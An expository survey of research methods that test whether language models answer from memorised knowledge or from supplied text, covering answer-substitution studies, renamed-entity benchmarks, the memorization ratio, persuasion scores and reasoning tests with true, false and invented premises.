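# Testing whether language models answer from memory or from the text in front of them, using changed facts and renamed worlds

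## Two sources of an answer, and what changing the names can show

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next from the words so far. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Many facts can then be recovered from those weights. Given only the words "The capital of Hungary is", a model will probably continue with "Budapest". Researchers call the facts a model can produce without being given a document its parametric knowledge ("parameters" is another word for weights), or more loosely its memory.

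The other source is the context, the text that comes with the question. A user may paste it in, or an experimenter may write it. Many products use retrieval, in which a system searches a collection for documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, described the two sources as having an "ambiguous and opaque division of labour".

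Memory and the supplied text are hardest to tell apart as sources when the subject is famous. Suppose a model receives a page stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites the page. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use this case to show that the output is the same whether the model took the answer from the page or answered from memory and then cited a page that agreed. They call the latter post-rationalisation, and it accounted for up to 57% of citations in their experiment. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before an answer, does not settle which source the model used either. Wallat and colleagues cite earlier work in which models sometimes relied heavily on this reasoning and sometimes merely generated it after the fact.

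### Why the source matters

Facts change after a model's training ends. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of men's football, where Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final has the old champion in its weights, and only a newer document can correct it.

Assistants make this kind of mistake in ordinary use. In 2025 journalists at public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants, and RNZ (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had each named Francis as Pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* adds that Olaf Scholz was named as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office. The organisers' summary, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, reports that a fifth of the answers had major accuracy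 problems, which include both invented and outdated information. These results don't show whether a model ignored a current page or the search returned an old one.

Assistants that search also show links, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. Models sometimes err by relying on memory, but retrieved text can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of scientific questions, takes the questions that a model answers correctly without documents and measures the share it gets wrong with retrieval.

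Recall also makes reading and reasoning harder to measure. Benchmarks, the fixed question sets that researchers use to compare models, end up in training data, and a model can then recall answers that it was supposed to work out. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) lists this contamination among the main reasons to doubt high scores. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites MuSiQue, a 2021 benchmark of multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from two or more places. Its designers meant the questions to be unanswerable without the accompanying texts, but Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26% without them.

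### One birthplace under four conditions

Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, in southern Germany. An experimenter can ask a language model "Where was Albert Einstein born?" with no document, with a true one, or with one that gives a false birthplace. The experimenter can also give the scientist and the towns invented names in the document, and then ask "Where was Anselm Drovek born?"

| Condition | Text supplied | Answer from memory | Answer from the text |
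| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No document | none | Ulm | none |
| True document | Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and went to school in Munich. | Ulm | Ulm |
| False birthplace | Albert Einstein was born in Bremen and went to school in Munich. | Ulm | Bremen |
| Invented names | Anselm Drovek was born in Morvelt and went to school in Sandrach. | none | Morvelt |

In the closed-book condition, the experimenter asks the question without giving the model a document. If the model answers "Ulm", it has the fact in memory, since few people would guess Ulm (a yes-or-no answer would be much easier to guess). A wrong answer means that the model cannot recall the birthplace, at least with this wording. In this condition, the memorised answer is also the right one, unless the memory is false. If the model answers "Munich", that is its memorised answer, and the experimenter should look for it in the other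 conditions.

A researcher who doesn't check whether a model remembers a fact can mistake ignorance of that fact for careful attention to the text. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models a false statement followed by a question about the same fact, in the style of "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" When the false statement concerned the author of a book, the smaller models almost never answered with the real author. When the researchers removed the false statement, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters still recalled none of the authors, so they had no memory that could have competed with the text.

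With the true document, "Ulm" is both the correct answer and the memorised one, so it doesn't show which source the model used, and only a wrong answer is informative. "Munich" suggests that the model picked the wrong town out of the sentence, unless it also answered "Munich" when asked without the document. In that case, a false memory has probably overridden the correct text.

The false-birthplace document separates the two sources. It is made by answer substitution, in which the experimenter replaces the correct answer in a passage with another entity so that the passage supports a false answer. An entity is a named person, place, organisation, work or event, and some studies also count dates and numbers. If the model has the true fact in memory, the edited passage creates a context-memory conflict. For example, Longpre and colleagues changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a sentence about the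 United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

Experimenters normally score such answers against the text, so "Bremen" counts as right and shows that the model used the document. "Ulm" is the memorised answer and counts as wrong. Any other town matches neither source. Longpre and colleagues count all three outcomes (original, substitute and other), and their memorization ratio is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers.

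A model may also answer "Ulm" because the experimenter left the name somewhere in the text. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) first edited the bodies of retrieved passages but not their titles. When they edited the titles too, the measured rate of answers from memory fell by roughly half. They also found a kind of answer that the three outcomes do not cover, in which the model gives the value in the document, adds the value from its own memory, and flags the source as apparently wrong. Such answers made up about a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model they tested, and under 1% for each of the five others.

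Their experiment applies the false-birthplace condition to answers with citations. After the correction, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory, depending on the model. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation, even though no retrieved passage still contained the claimed value. The rate also depends on the size of the change. Qwen2.5-7B kept to its memory in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A percentage from this kind of test therefore describes a model together with a particular kind of edit, not a fixed trait of the model.

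The document about Anselm Drovek is a renamed version, which replaces the real names with invented ones but keeps the original structure and relations. "Morvelt" is the right answer and, short of a lucky guess, can only have come from the text. "Sandrach" is a reading error, with no competing memory to explain it. "Ulm" would be surprising, because it would mean that the model had linked the invented name to the real person, which is called re-identification. One short sentence gives few clues to that person's identity, but a full biography that still mentioned relativity and the 1921 Nobel Prize would give more. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) looked for such answers among the errors that nine models made on renamed documents. On questions that required reasoning, the shortcut rate, the share of wrong answers that reproduced the original real-world answer, was between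 1.0% and 3.2%.

### Conflict and absence

The documents about Bremen and Morvelt both contain something untrue of the real world, but they test different things. Changing a fact about a known person makes memory and the text disagree, so the result shows which source the answer follows. The model has no memory of an invented person, so comparing its score with the score on the real-named version shows how much memory contributed to the latter.

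A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. It might answer "Bremen" every time, and so appear to rely wholly on the text, yet make more mistakes about Drovek than about Einstein because familiar names help it follow a long passage. Or it might read passages about unfamiliar people well but still answer "Ulm" when the text says "Bremen".

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which tests a way of converting documents into small add-on sets of weights, tests the two cases separately. For "novel facts" it uses passages about fictional people, organisations and places, after a check that the unaided model answers the questions no better than chance. For "strong prior conflict" it edits passages to contradict facts that the unaided model gets right, such as the location of a well-known landmark. The closed-book check confirms that the model lacks the relevant memory in the first case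 and has it in the second.

Tighidet and colleagues found signs of both effects in a single set of documents. As they replaced more of the entities in each text, accuracy fell until the share neared half, then partly recovered as it approached the whole. If only unfamiliarity lowered accuracy, the fully renamed documents should have been the hardest. Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to conflict, since a half-renamed document contains false statements about people and places that the model still recognises.

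Augenstein reports that contradictions between memory and text are rare in the documents search systems actually retrieve, and that artificial datasets exaggerate their importance. Tests with false documents are still a good way to find out which source an answer came from, but they are a poor guide to how often an assistant has to choose between the two.

### Subtracting one score from another

Measuring what memory contributes requires testing a model both with and without the documents. In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 questions about real people and then the same 100 with invented names. Closed-book, meaning without the documents, it gets 40 right with real names and none with invented ones, so memory alone accounts for 40 correct answers. With documents that contain everything needed, it gets 90 right with real names and 82 with invented ones, so memory still adds 8.

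Gu and colleagues call this difference the knowledge advantage gap. As expected, models in their closed-book tests scored about 20 out of 100 on questions with real names and close to zero on renamed ones.

The 8-point gap is a net difference, so it does not show that the model recalled eight answers. Familiar names might have led the model to correct eleven answers and get three others wrong. A small gap is also ambiguous, as Tighidet and colleagues warn, because it can mean that a model reads equally well in both settings or does poorly in both. In their results, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a gap of only 1.4 points but ranked seventh of nine in accuracy on renamed documents.

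The subtraction also assumes that the two tasks are equally hard apart from memory. The assumption is easier to see when written out:

score with real names − score with invented names = *M* + *D*

Here *M* is the contribution of memory, and *D* is the number of points lost because the renamed task is harder for some other reason. The gap equals *M* only if *D* is zero. If awkward invented names lower the model's score by 5 points in the example above, memory accounts for the other 3 points of the 8-point gap. If renaming made the task easier, *D* would be negative and the gap would be smaller than *M*.

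Tighidet and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier benchmark, CofCa. They argue that it compared real and fictitious material using two different sets of passages and questions, so differences between the sets could explain the whole reported gap. Gu and colleagues try to keep *D* small by using the same sentences and relations in both versions and by renaming consistently, so that if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. This removes the most obvious differences, though an invented name may still be harder for a model to process than a real one.

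### The entity-marker test of 2015

Researchers were hiding names to block outside knowledge well before today's language models. In 2015, Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind built a reading test from CNN and Daily Mail articles that came with bullet-point summaries. They removed one entity from a bullet point, and a system had to read the article and fill the gap. This gave them over a million training examples with little effort. But a system might fill the gap from world knowledge, or from word patterns common in the news, without understanding the article. So they used software to find the named entities and replace every mention of each one with the same numbered marker. They assigned the numbers arbitrarily and shuffled them, so a system could not learn that a given number usually stood for a given politician.

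Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, accepted the reasoning for the markers but found that the grouping software made mistakes and that some items became very difficult or impossible even for a human reader. The rest were easier than people had supposed. Fairly simple systems reached 73.6% on the CNN articles and 76.6% on the Daily Mail ones, mostly by matching single sentences. Chen and colleagues thought these scores were close to the ceiling because faults in the preparation of the data caused most of the remaining errors.

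A numbered marker removes the memorised fact, but it also hides whether the thing is a person, a town or a football club, which a reader can usually tell from a name. Gu and colleagues use invented names that keep this information, so a renamed university still has a name that sounds like a university's.

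## Swapping the answer inside a real passage

The 2015 test hid every name behind a numbered marker. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues at Apple and the University of California, Irvine, instead replaced the correct name in the passage with a wrong but real one. Later studies adopted both their procedure and their scoring method. But their results come from an earlier generation of models. The largest had 11 billion parameters, and none was an assistant of the kind people use today. The team fine-tuned general language models, training them further on the narrow task of reading a question and a single passage and giving a short answer.

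### From a question to a conflict

Each item starts as a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer. Software first discards the item unless the answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number. It also links the answer to its entry in Wikidata, a public database that lists alternative names for entities. A program then picks a replacement and substitutes it for every mention of the answer in the passage.

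In the passage about the United States declaring war on Germany, the program replaced Germany with Taiwan, which it drew from a list of places that also included Argentina and Brazil. A later sentence that began "Germany would go on" now begins "Taiwan would go on". Nothing else changed, so anyone who knows a little history can tell that something is wrong.

Longpre and colleagues chose replacement answers in four ways. For each, the table shows a possible edit to a passage about the gates of heaven, where the original answer is Saint Peter, and how human readers rated samples of passages edited that way.

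| Substitution | Source of the replacement | "Saint Peter" becomes | Fluent | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (original passage) | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Same type | another answer of the same type in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Different type | an answer of another type in the dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not rated |
| By popularity | a Wikidata entity of the same type, with a chosen level of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
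| Alias | another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |

The researchers rated 80 to 100 items of each kind themselves. A passage counted as fluent if the new name fitted grammatically. To check correctness, a rater read the question and the edited passage and highlighted the answer, which had to match the replacement. It did in 82% of same-type swaps. Raters also missed the expected answer in 9% of the original passages, so swapping does not account for every miss. Still, human readers missed the expected answer in nearly a fifth of the same-type swaps, so a model that misses it has not necessarily answered from memory.

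Swaps that replace the answer with another of the same type are the main test of conflict between a model's memory and the passage. Alias swaps are a control, because using another name for the same person, such as "Simon Peter", changes the wording but not the fact. Swaps to a different type are deliberately absurd.

Random draws can also be absurd by accident. When Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) repeated the procedure in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, one passage had the Lions playing "Heartbreak Hotel" on Thanksgiving. More recent models react strongly to absurd swaps. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested models that grade answers against a reference answer. When both answers contained the same swapped entity, the grader only had to accept the match. On questions from one dataset, Llama-3.1-70B did so 94.1% of the time if the swap was plausible and 45.3%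 of the time if it was random. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) found that models also follow a false document far more often when another model has written it from scratch than when it is a real passage with the answer swapped.

### Counting the answers

Longpre and colleagues scored only the questions a model had answered correctly with the original passage. Their memorization ratio, original / (original + substitute), can hide large differences between models.

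The ratio excludes answers that are neither the original nor the substitute. If a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are the original, 60 the substitute and 20 something else, its ratio is 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%. A second model that gives 10 originals, 30 substitutes and 60 other answers has a ratio of 10 / (10 + 30), which is also 25%, although it gave the answer in the passage half as often.

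The memorization ratio was 29.5% on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries with Wikipedia passages, but Longpre and colleagues wrote on their conference poster that models repeated the original answer "29.5% of time". For the model trained on that dataset, the original answer never made up much more than 20% of all answers.

### What the models did

The main model was a version of T5, a Google model that writes its answer word by word. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned it on Natural Questions, then tested it on four sets of swapped passages. The ratio was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. It was 9.3% on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

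So most of the "memory" in this experiment seems to have come from the fine-tuning itself. Chen and colleagues later checked this with a different model and reached the same conclusion. With every passage swapped, the ratio was 4.1% for answers the model had seen in fine-tuning and 0.5% for the rest. A model fine-tuned on a particular set of questions and answers is a special case, and its behavior may be a poor guide to how a present-day assistant handles a fact it learned from general text.

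The raw counts look worse than the ratios because the model seldom gave the substitute answer more than half the time. Chen and colleagues restate the Natural Questions result as 17% original answers and 47% substitutes, which leaves 36% for everything else. A second version of the model, trained on NewsQA, gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

Longpre and colleagues read 40 answers from the same-type swaps that matched neither the original answer nor the substitute. Of these, 47.5% appeared nowhere in the passage, and another 17.5% were unrelated words copied from it. Some were misclassified because the scoring demanded an exact match. Variants of the original answer, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", made up 7.5% of the sample, and variants of the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", made up 12.5%. Counting these correctly would raise the ratio from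 about 27% to about 28%, so strict matching has little effect on it.

Some of the invented answers are harder to classify. One passage was changed to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken". When asked for the meaning, the model answered "the oiled bird". That looks like a half-remembered translation, but the ratio doesn't count it.

The alias swaps suggest that editing the passage causes some errors by itself. These swaps contradict nothing, yet the model gave an answer other than the two accepted names at least 15% of the time. In the sample that the team read, 40% of these answers were the original answer in a slightly different form. RoBERTa, which can only mark a stretch of the passage as its answer, almost never gave the original, as expected, since the edit had removed it from the passage. But it still answered incorrectly on at least 15% of the questions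 it had answered correctly before the edit, and on 27% for NewsQA.

The model's confidence gave some indication that the passage conflicted with its memory. On questions similar to its training data, it was more confident with the original passage than with the swapped one in about 74% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. A system could use this to decide when not to answer. But as Longpre and colleagues point out, that would replace wrong answers with no answers, and the model would still neglect the passage.

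### What made the original answer more likely

The team fine-tuned T5 models of 60 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose with model size from under 15% to at least 50%, with no sign of levelling off. The 11-billion-parameter model also had a higher ratio on questions whose answers were absent from the training set, so fine-tuning cannot fully explain the ratio in larger models.

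The model kept the original answer more often when it was a number or date than when it was a name. When a name replaced a number or date, the model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. This seems reasonable, because a passage that gives "Mary Quant" as the date a war began is not trustworthy. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this tendency could give some protection against planted misinformation.

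The fame of the replacement name also mattered, at least for questions about people. The team sorted replacement names into five groups by Wikipedia page views and put one from each group into the same passage. On familiar questions, the model gave the replacement as its answer more often when the name was more famous, but there was no clear pattern on questions with unfamiliar answers.

The most important finding in practice was that training on worse passages led to higher memorization ratios. Longpre and colleagues trained some models on the passage that a search system ranked first, and others on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often. If the passage often lacks the answer, training pushes the model to produce the answer without relying on it. Models that always had a passage containing the answer showed little memorization.

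### Training on swapped passages

Perfect passages take a lot of work to collect, so Longpre and colleagues used retrieved passages that contained the answer. They replaced the answer in each with another of the same type, so that only the passage could supply the right answer. Adding these altered passages to the training data enlarged it by about a quarter.

The ratio fell to 2.6% or less on all four test sets. That is not very surprising, since the training and test items came from the same editing procedure, and a model could learn to handle that procedure specifically. The scores on unedited passages are better evidence. Accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions whose answers were new to the model, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA, which matches the paper's claimed gain of 4 to 7 points. Accuracy on the training questions themselves fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, presumably because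 some of the earlier accuracy had come from recall.

The method is still in use. *Context-DPO* (2024) has a language model write a true passage and then swaps the entity, because a model asked to write a false passage directly may ignore or contradict the false fact. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) uses a swapped version of Natural Questions as a test. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset for training models to keep to the supplied text, leaves updating pronouns and abbreviations to future work, so a passage in which a woman has replaced a man may still call her "he". Renaming every entity in a document, as Gu and colleagues do, is one way to avoid such mismatches.

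*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) applied the ratio to larger models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and tried to lower it without retraining. The best results generally came from combining explicit instructions, questions that ask for an opinion stated in the text, and worked examples containing false facts. On GPT-3.5, this cut the ratio in reading comprehension by 32.2% compared with a plain prompt.

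### Many passages instead of one

Chen and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, doubted that a single passage was a fair test, because most search-based systems of the time read many. They used Fusion-in-Decoder, a system built on the 770-million-parameter T5, which processes each retrieved passage separately with the question, then uses all of them to write the answer. They swapped the answer in every passage that mentioned it.

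| Passages in training and testing | Natural Questions: retrieved text contains the answer | Natural Questions: memorization ratio | TriviaQA: memorization ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 2.0% | 14.5% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 2.1% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

TriviaQA is a set of quiz questions. On both datasets the ratio was far lower with 100 passages than with one. When they gave the model trained on 100 passages only one passage at test time, its ratio was 1.5% on Natural Questions and 13.3% on TriviaQA, where the model trained on one passage had a ratio of 34.8%. The model's reliance on the text therefore came mostly from training in which the text usually held the answer, rather than from many agreeing passages overwhelming its memory. This fits the retrieval result of Longpre and colleagues quite well,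 and the two studies disagree less than their headline numbers make it seem.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model falls back on memory to settle conflicts between passages. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages for a Natural Questions item mentioned the answer. When the researchers swapped the answer in a random half of these passages, the model gave the original 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA, it gave the original 59% of the time and the substitute 15%.

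I expect some of that lean comes from the clumsiness of the swaps, which their data let us partly check. Among answers the model had not seen in fine-tuning, the memorization ratio with half the passages swapped was 62%. A ratio of 50% would mean no lean either way. With replacements that were valid answers to another reading of the same question, the ratio was 55%.

A model can have a low ratio without understanding the text. In another test, Chen and colleagues left the answer in place but changed the verb, so that a passage about an American football team said the 1995 Bills "did not win" their division. The passage no longer supported "1995" as the year of the team's last division win. Even where the edit changed every sentence containing the answer, the model with 100 passages still gave the original answer 71% of the time. With "might win", the figure was 84%. The model was copying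 a likely-looking string from the page. They also warn that memorisation will not stay rare in models with much richer memories, or where retrieval is much worse.

### Measuring how far a passage moves an answer

The memorization ratio has a further weakness. Longpre and colleagues tested a model only on questions it had answered correctly with the original passage in view, but it could have copied those answers from the passage. If the model then gives the substitute answer, this may show only that it had no memory of the fact, as with the small models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) note in an appendix to *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* that, among questions with the lowest ratios, the ratio cannot distinguish facts the model knew but set aside in favor of the passage from facts it may never have known.

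Their main objections are that studies usually report one ratio for a whole model, which hides differences between entities and between passages, and that they look only at passages that contradict memory. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that reads "Harry hugged Voldemort" and must say how friendly the two are. What the model learned about Harry Potter in training should affect its answer. If it reads that Susie hugged Alia, it has little to go on except the sentence.

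They therefore measure how much a context changes the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. The persuasion score belongs to one context and one question:

persuasion = Σ p(answer | context, question) × log [ p(answer | context, question) / p(answer | question) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers. The probability without the context, p(answer | question), is an average over all the contexts in the test. If a context leaves the probabilities at that average, its persuasion score is zero, and the further it moves them, the higher the score. Scores are in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. The susceptibility score for a question about a particular entity is the average persuasion score over all the contexts. It is the mutual information between context and answer, which measures how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer.

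An invented example shows the scale. A model reads one of two equally likely sentences about an unknown person, each naming a different birthplace, and always repeats the birthplace it read. Averaged over both sentences, each answer has a probability of 50%, and each sentence raises the one it names to 100%. Both persuasion scores and the susceptibility are therefore log 2, or about 0.69. If the person is Einstein instead, the model gives "Ulm" a probability of 95% after a sentence naming Ulm and 75% after one naming Bremen, with "Bremen" taking the rest each time. The persuasion scores are then about 0.05 and 0.03, and the susceptibility is about 0.04.

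Du and colleagues computed these scores for six Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The tests covered 122 topics, such as capitals and official languages, each with 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 had invented. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones on 73 topics for open questions and 61 for yes-or-no questions. The smallest model showed no significant difference on any topic, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real entities. Susceptibility tended to be lower for entities that appeared near their answers more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

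A context sentence that mentioned the entity being asked about was nearly always more persuasive than one that did not. Adding "definitely" increased persuasiveness mainly for yes-or-no questions.

The scores measure a shift towards any answer, so they cannot replace a count of which answer the model gave. A context can have a high persuasion score because it pushed the model towards some third answer. Du and colleagues tested whether contexts that got the 6.9-billion-parameter model to give their answer had higher persuasion scores than contexts that failed to. The scores were significantly higher for 59% of topics with open questions, but only 34% with yes-or-no questions. They also approximated each answer by its first token, a word or piece of a word, so their method can't distinguish answers that begin with the same token.

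## Reasoning from true, false and invented premises

Most of the tests described so far only require the model to find a fact in the supplied text and repeat it. In a reasoning test, the answer might not appear in the text, and the model has to derive it from premises, which are statements it must take as given. Memory can still affect the result, because a model that learned in training whether the conclusion is true of the real world can skip the derivation.

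To separate memory from reasoning, researchers pose the same inference with three kinds of premises.

| Premises | Text | Question | Answer from the text | Answer from memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | Every cat is a mammal. Every mammal is an animal. Fae is a cat. | Is Fae an animal? | yes | yes |
| False | Every cat is an insect. Every insect is a plant. Fae is a cat. | Is Fae a plant? | yes | no |
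| Invented | Every wumpus is a yumpus. Every yumpus is a tumpus. Fae is a wumpus. | Is Fae a tumpus? | yes | none |

The logic is identical in each row, so a system that attended only to logical form would do equally well on all of them. Suppose a model scores 90 with true premises and 60 with false ones. That gap could mean that memory helps with the true premises, that it gets in the way with the false ones, or some of each. If the model scores 88 with invented premises, memory hardly helps and does a lot of harm. If it scores 62, nearly the whole gap is help. Written out:

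true − false = (true − invented) + (invented − false)

The first bracket measures how much memory helps, and the second measures how much it hurts. Answer substitution provides only the false condition, so it can't separate the two effects.

Invented premises neither match nor contradict known facts, but their unfamiliar words may make the problems harder. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B solved 52.5% of problems with false categories and only 35.9% with invented ones, where a solution counted only if every intermediate step was right. The gap probably arose because a small model had difficulty with words like "wumpus", not because false premises helped it.

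### Proofs about cats and wumpuses

The wumpuses come from PrOntoQA, a program that generates logic problems together with their proofs (Saparov and He, 2022, *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*). The program first builds a hierarchy of three to ten categories, some with properties. It then places an individual such as Fae in one category and moves up the hierarchy for one, three or five steps. Every step uses the same rule: if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. Finally, it turns the hierarchy into sentences and adds distractors so that a model can't guess the answer from the wording.

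The program uses made-up category names for the invented version. For the false version, it arranges real categories at random, which produces statements like "All mammals are cats". The true version uses three hierarchies that Saparov and He wrote by hand.

They tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, in September 2022. They ran 48 experiments with 400 problems each. Each prompt contained eight solved problems, each with a chain of thought, followed by a new problem. Only the largest InstructGPT model did better than chance, so the main results concern that model.

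The model did much better with true categories than with invented ones, and only slightly worse with false categories than with invented ones. Memory therefore mostly helped in this experiment, most clearly on long proofs. With true categories, accuracy did not fall when the proof grew from three steps to five. Without them, it fell to chance on five-step problems whose sentences came in the reverse order of the proof. Saparov and He think the model used its background knowledge to skip steps. This is plausible, since a model that has learned that cats are animals doesn't need the steps in between. The true problems were also less varied, drawing on only three hierarchies, which may explain some of the advantage.

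The sentences are simple enough for software to translate the model's chain of thought back into logic and check every line. On five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of the steps followed strictly from what came before. The typical first mistake was a valid step that didn't lead toward the answer. For example, the model might need to decide whether Fae, a carnivore, is herbivorous, given that carnivores are not herbivorous and that carnivores are mammals. It would conclude that Fae is a mammal and carry on from there. So the model could usually make valid individual inferences about invented categories such as wumpuses, but it had trouble choosing which step to take next. Familiar categories seem to have helped it choose.

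### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

Psychologists had been running similar experiments on people for decades, often with syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Many people accept that if all students read and some readers write essays, then some students must write essays. They are much less likely to accept the same argument when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors". Both versions are invalid because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, might not include any students. People reason better when the subject matter supports the correct inference and worse when it conflicts with it, which psychologists call a content effect.

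In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern in language models. They wrote new problems in believable, belief-violating and nonsense versions, since models might have seen the classic ones in training. The later version of their study covers five models, including Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and members of Google's PaLM 2 family. It also covers 985 people from the United Kingdom, 360 of whom the team recruited later for one of the tasks.

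In the easiest task, the model or person had to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models did well even when the premise was false, and Lampinen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of content on accuracy.

Syllogisms were harder, and both the people and all five models were more accurate on them when logic and belief agreed. Most of the effect came from arguments with believable conclusions, which both people and models tended to call valid whether or not they were. When the conclusions were unbelievable, most of them relied more on the logic.

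Another problem with using nonsense syllogisms as a baseline is that invented words remove the influence of belief but not a model's bias towards one answer. GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla strongly tended to call any nonsense argument valid. A model that always answers "valid" gets every valid argument right and every invalid one wrong, so its average score depends on the proportion of each in the test.

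The hardest task was the Wason selection task, a card puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, but most people choose the D and the 3. They do much better when the cards stand for people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

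In the new experiment, people did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people and did better with realistic rules too, although for two of the five models the difference was only marginally significant. The nonsense version is a poor baseline in this task. Its rules have the form "if the cards have more bem, then they have less stope", and Lampinen and colleagues point out that this form changes the inference as well as the names, and may make the inference more direct.

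### Reading about the Zogloxians

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, applied the three-way comparison to reading comprehension. They took 50 simple factual questions that ChatGPT answered correctly without a text, and wrote three one-sentence contexts for each. For one question, the supported version had Mary Wollstonecraft fighting for women's rights, the contradicting version had her fighting for immigrants' rights, and the imaginary version had the Zogloxians fighting for women's rights. The model had to copy its answer from the sentence, or reply "None" if the sentence did not contain one.

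On these plain statements, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral all did nearly perfectly with supported facts and almost as well with imaginary ones. Their results differed on contradicting facts. GPT-3.5 scored below 70 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. GPT-4 also scored below 70 with one prompt, but with a differently worded prompt it was practically unaffected, as were Llama 2 and Mixtral. The selection of questions relied on ChatGPT's memory, so the other models may not have memorized some of the facts. Most models also handled plain negation. When told that the Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights and asked what the Zogloxians fought for, the models usually replied "None", though Mixtral did so less reliably.

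When models failed on the plain contradicting statements, they gave the real-world answer only 7% of the time. In the other 93% of errors they replied "None", even though the statement clearly answered the question. The memorization ratio would leave out all of the "None" replies, so a model can make many errors because of a conflict and still have a low ratio.

All the models did far worse when the sentence described something merely possible or supposed. Basmov and colleagues rewrote the contexts with "might have" or as conditionals, such as one saying that the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. Asked what the Zogloxians fought for, a careful reader should reply "None", since the text doesn't say that they fought for anything. The "might have" sentences were especially hard. The team found that in about 95% of ChatGPT's errors on the rewritten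 imaginary contexts, which also included negated ones, the model answered as if the sentence were a plain statement.

Some of these errors are easier to excuse than others. If a text says that the Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights, a helpful person could well give "women's rights" as the best available answer. The same answer is much harder to excuse when the text uses the conditional, which implies that they did not fight for them.

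Memory can't explain these errors, because no model has learned facts about Zogloxians. The models failed to distinguish what the text supposed from what it asserted. With real subjects, memory also had an effect, and models did worst on suppositions that matched a real fact. If the text only supposes that Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights, the right reply is still "None", but the supposed answer agrees with memory and the model tends to give it.

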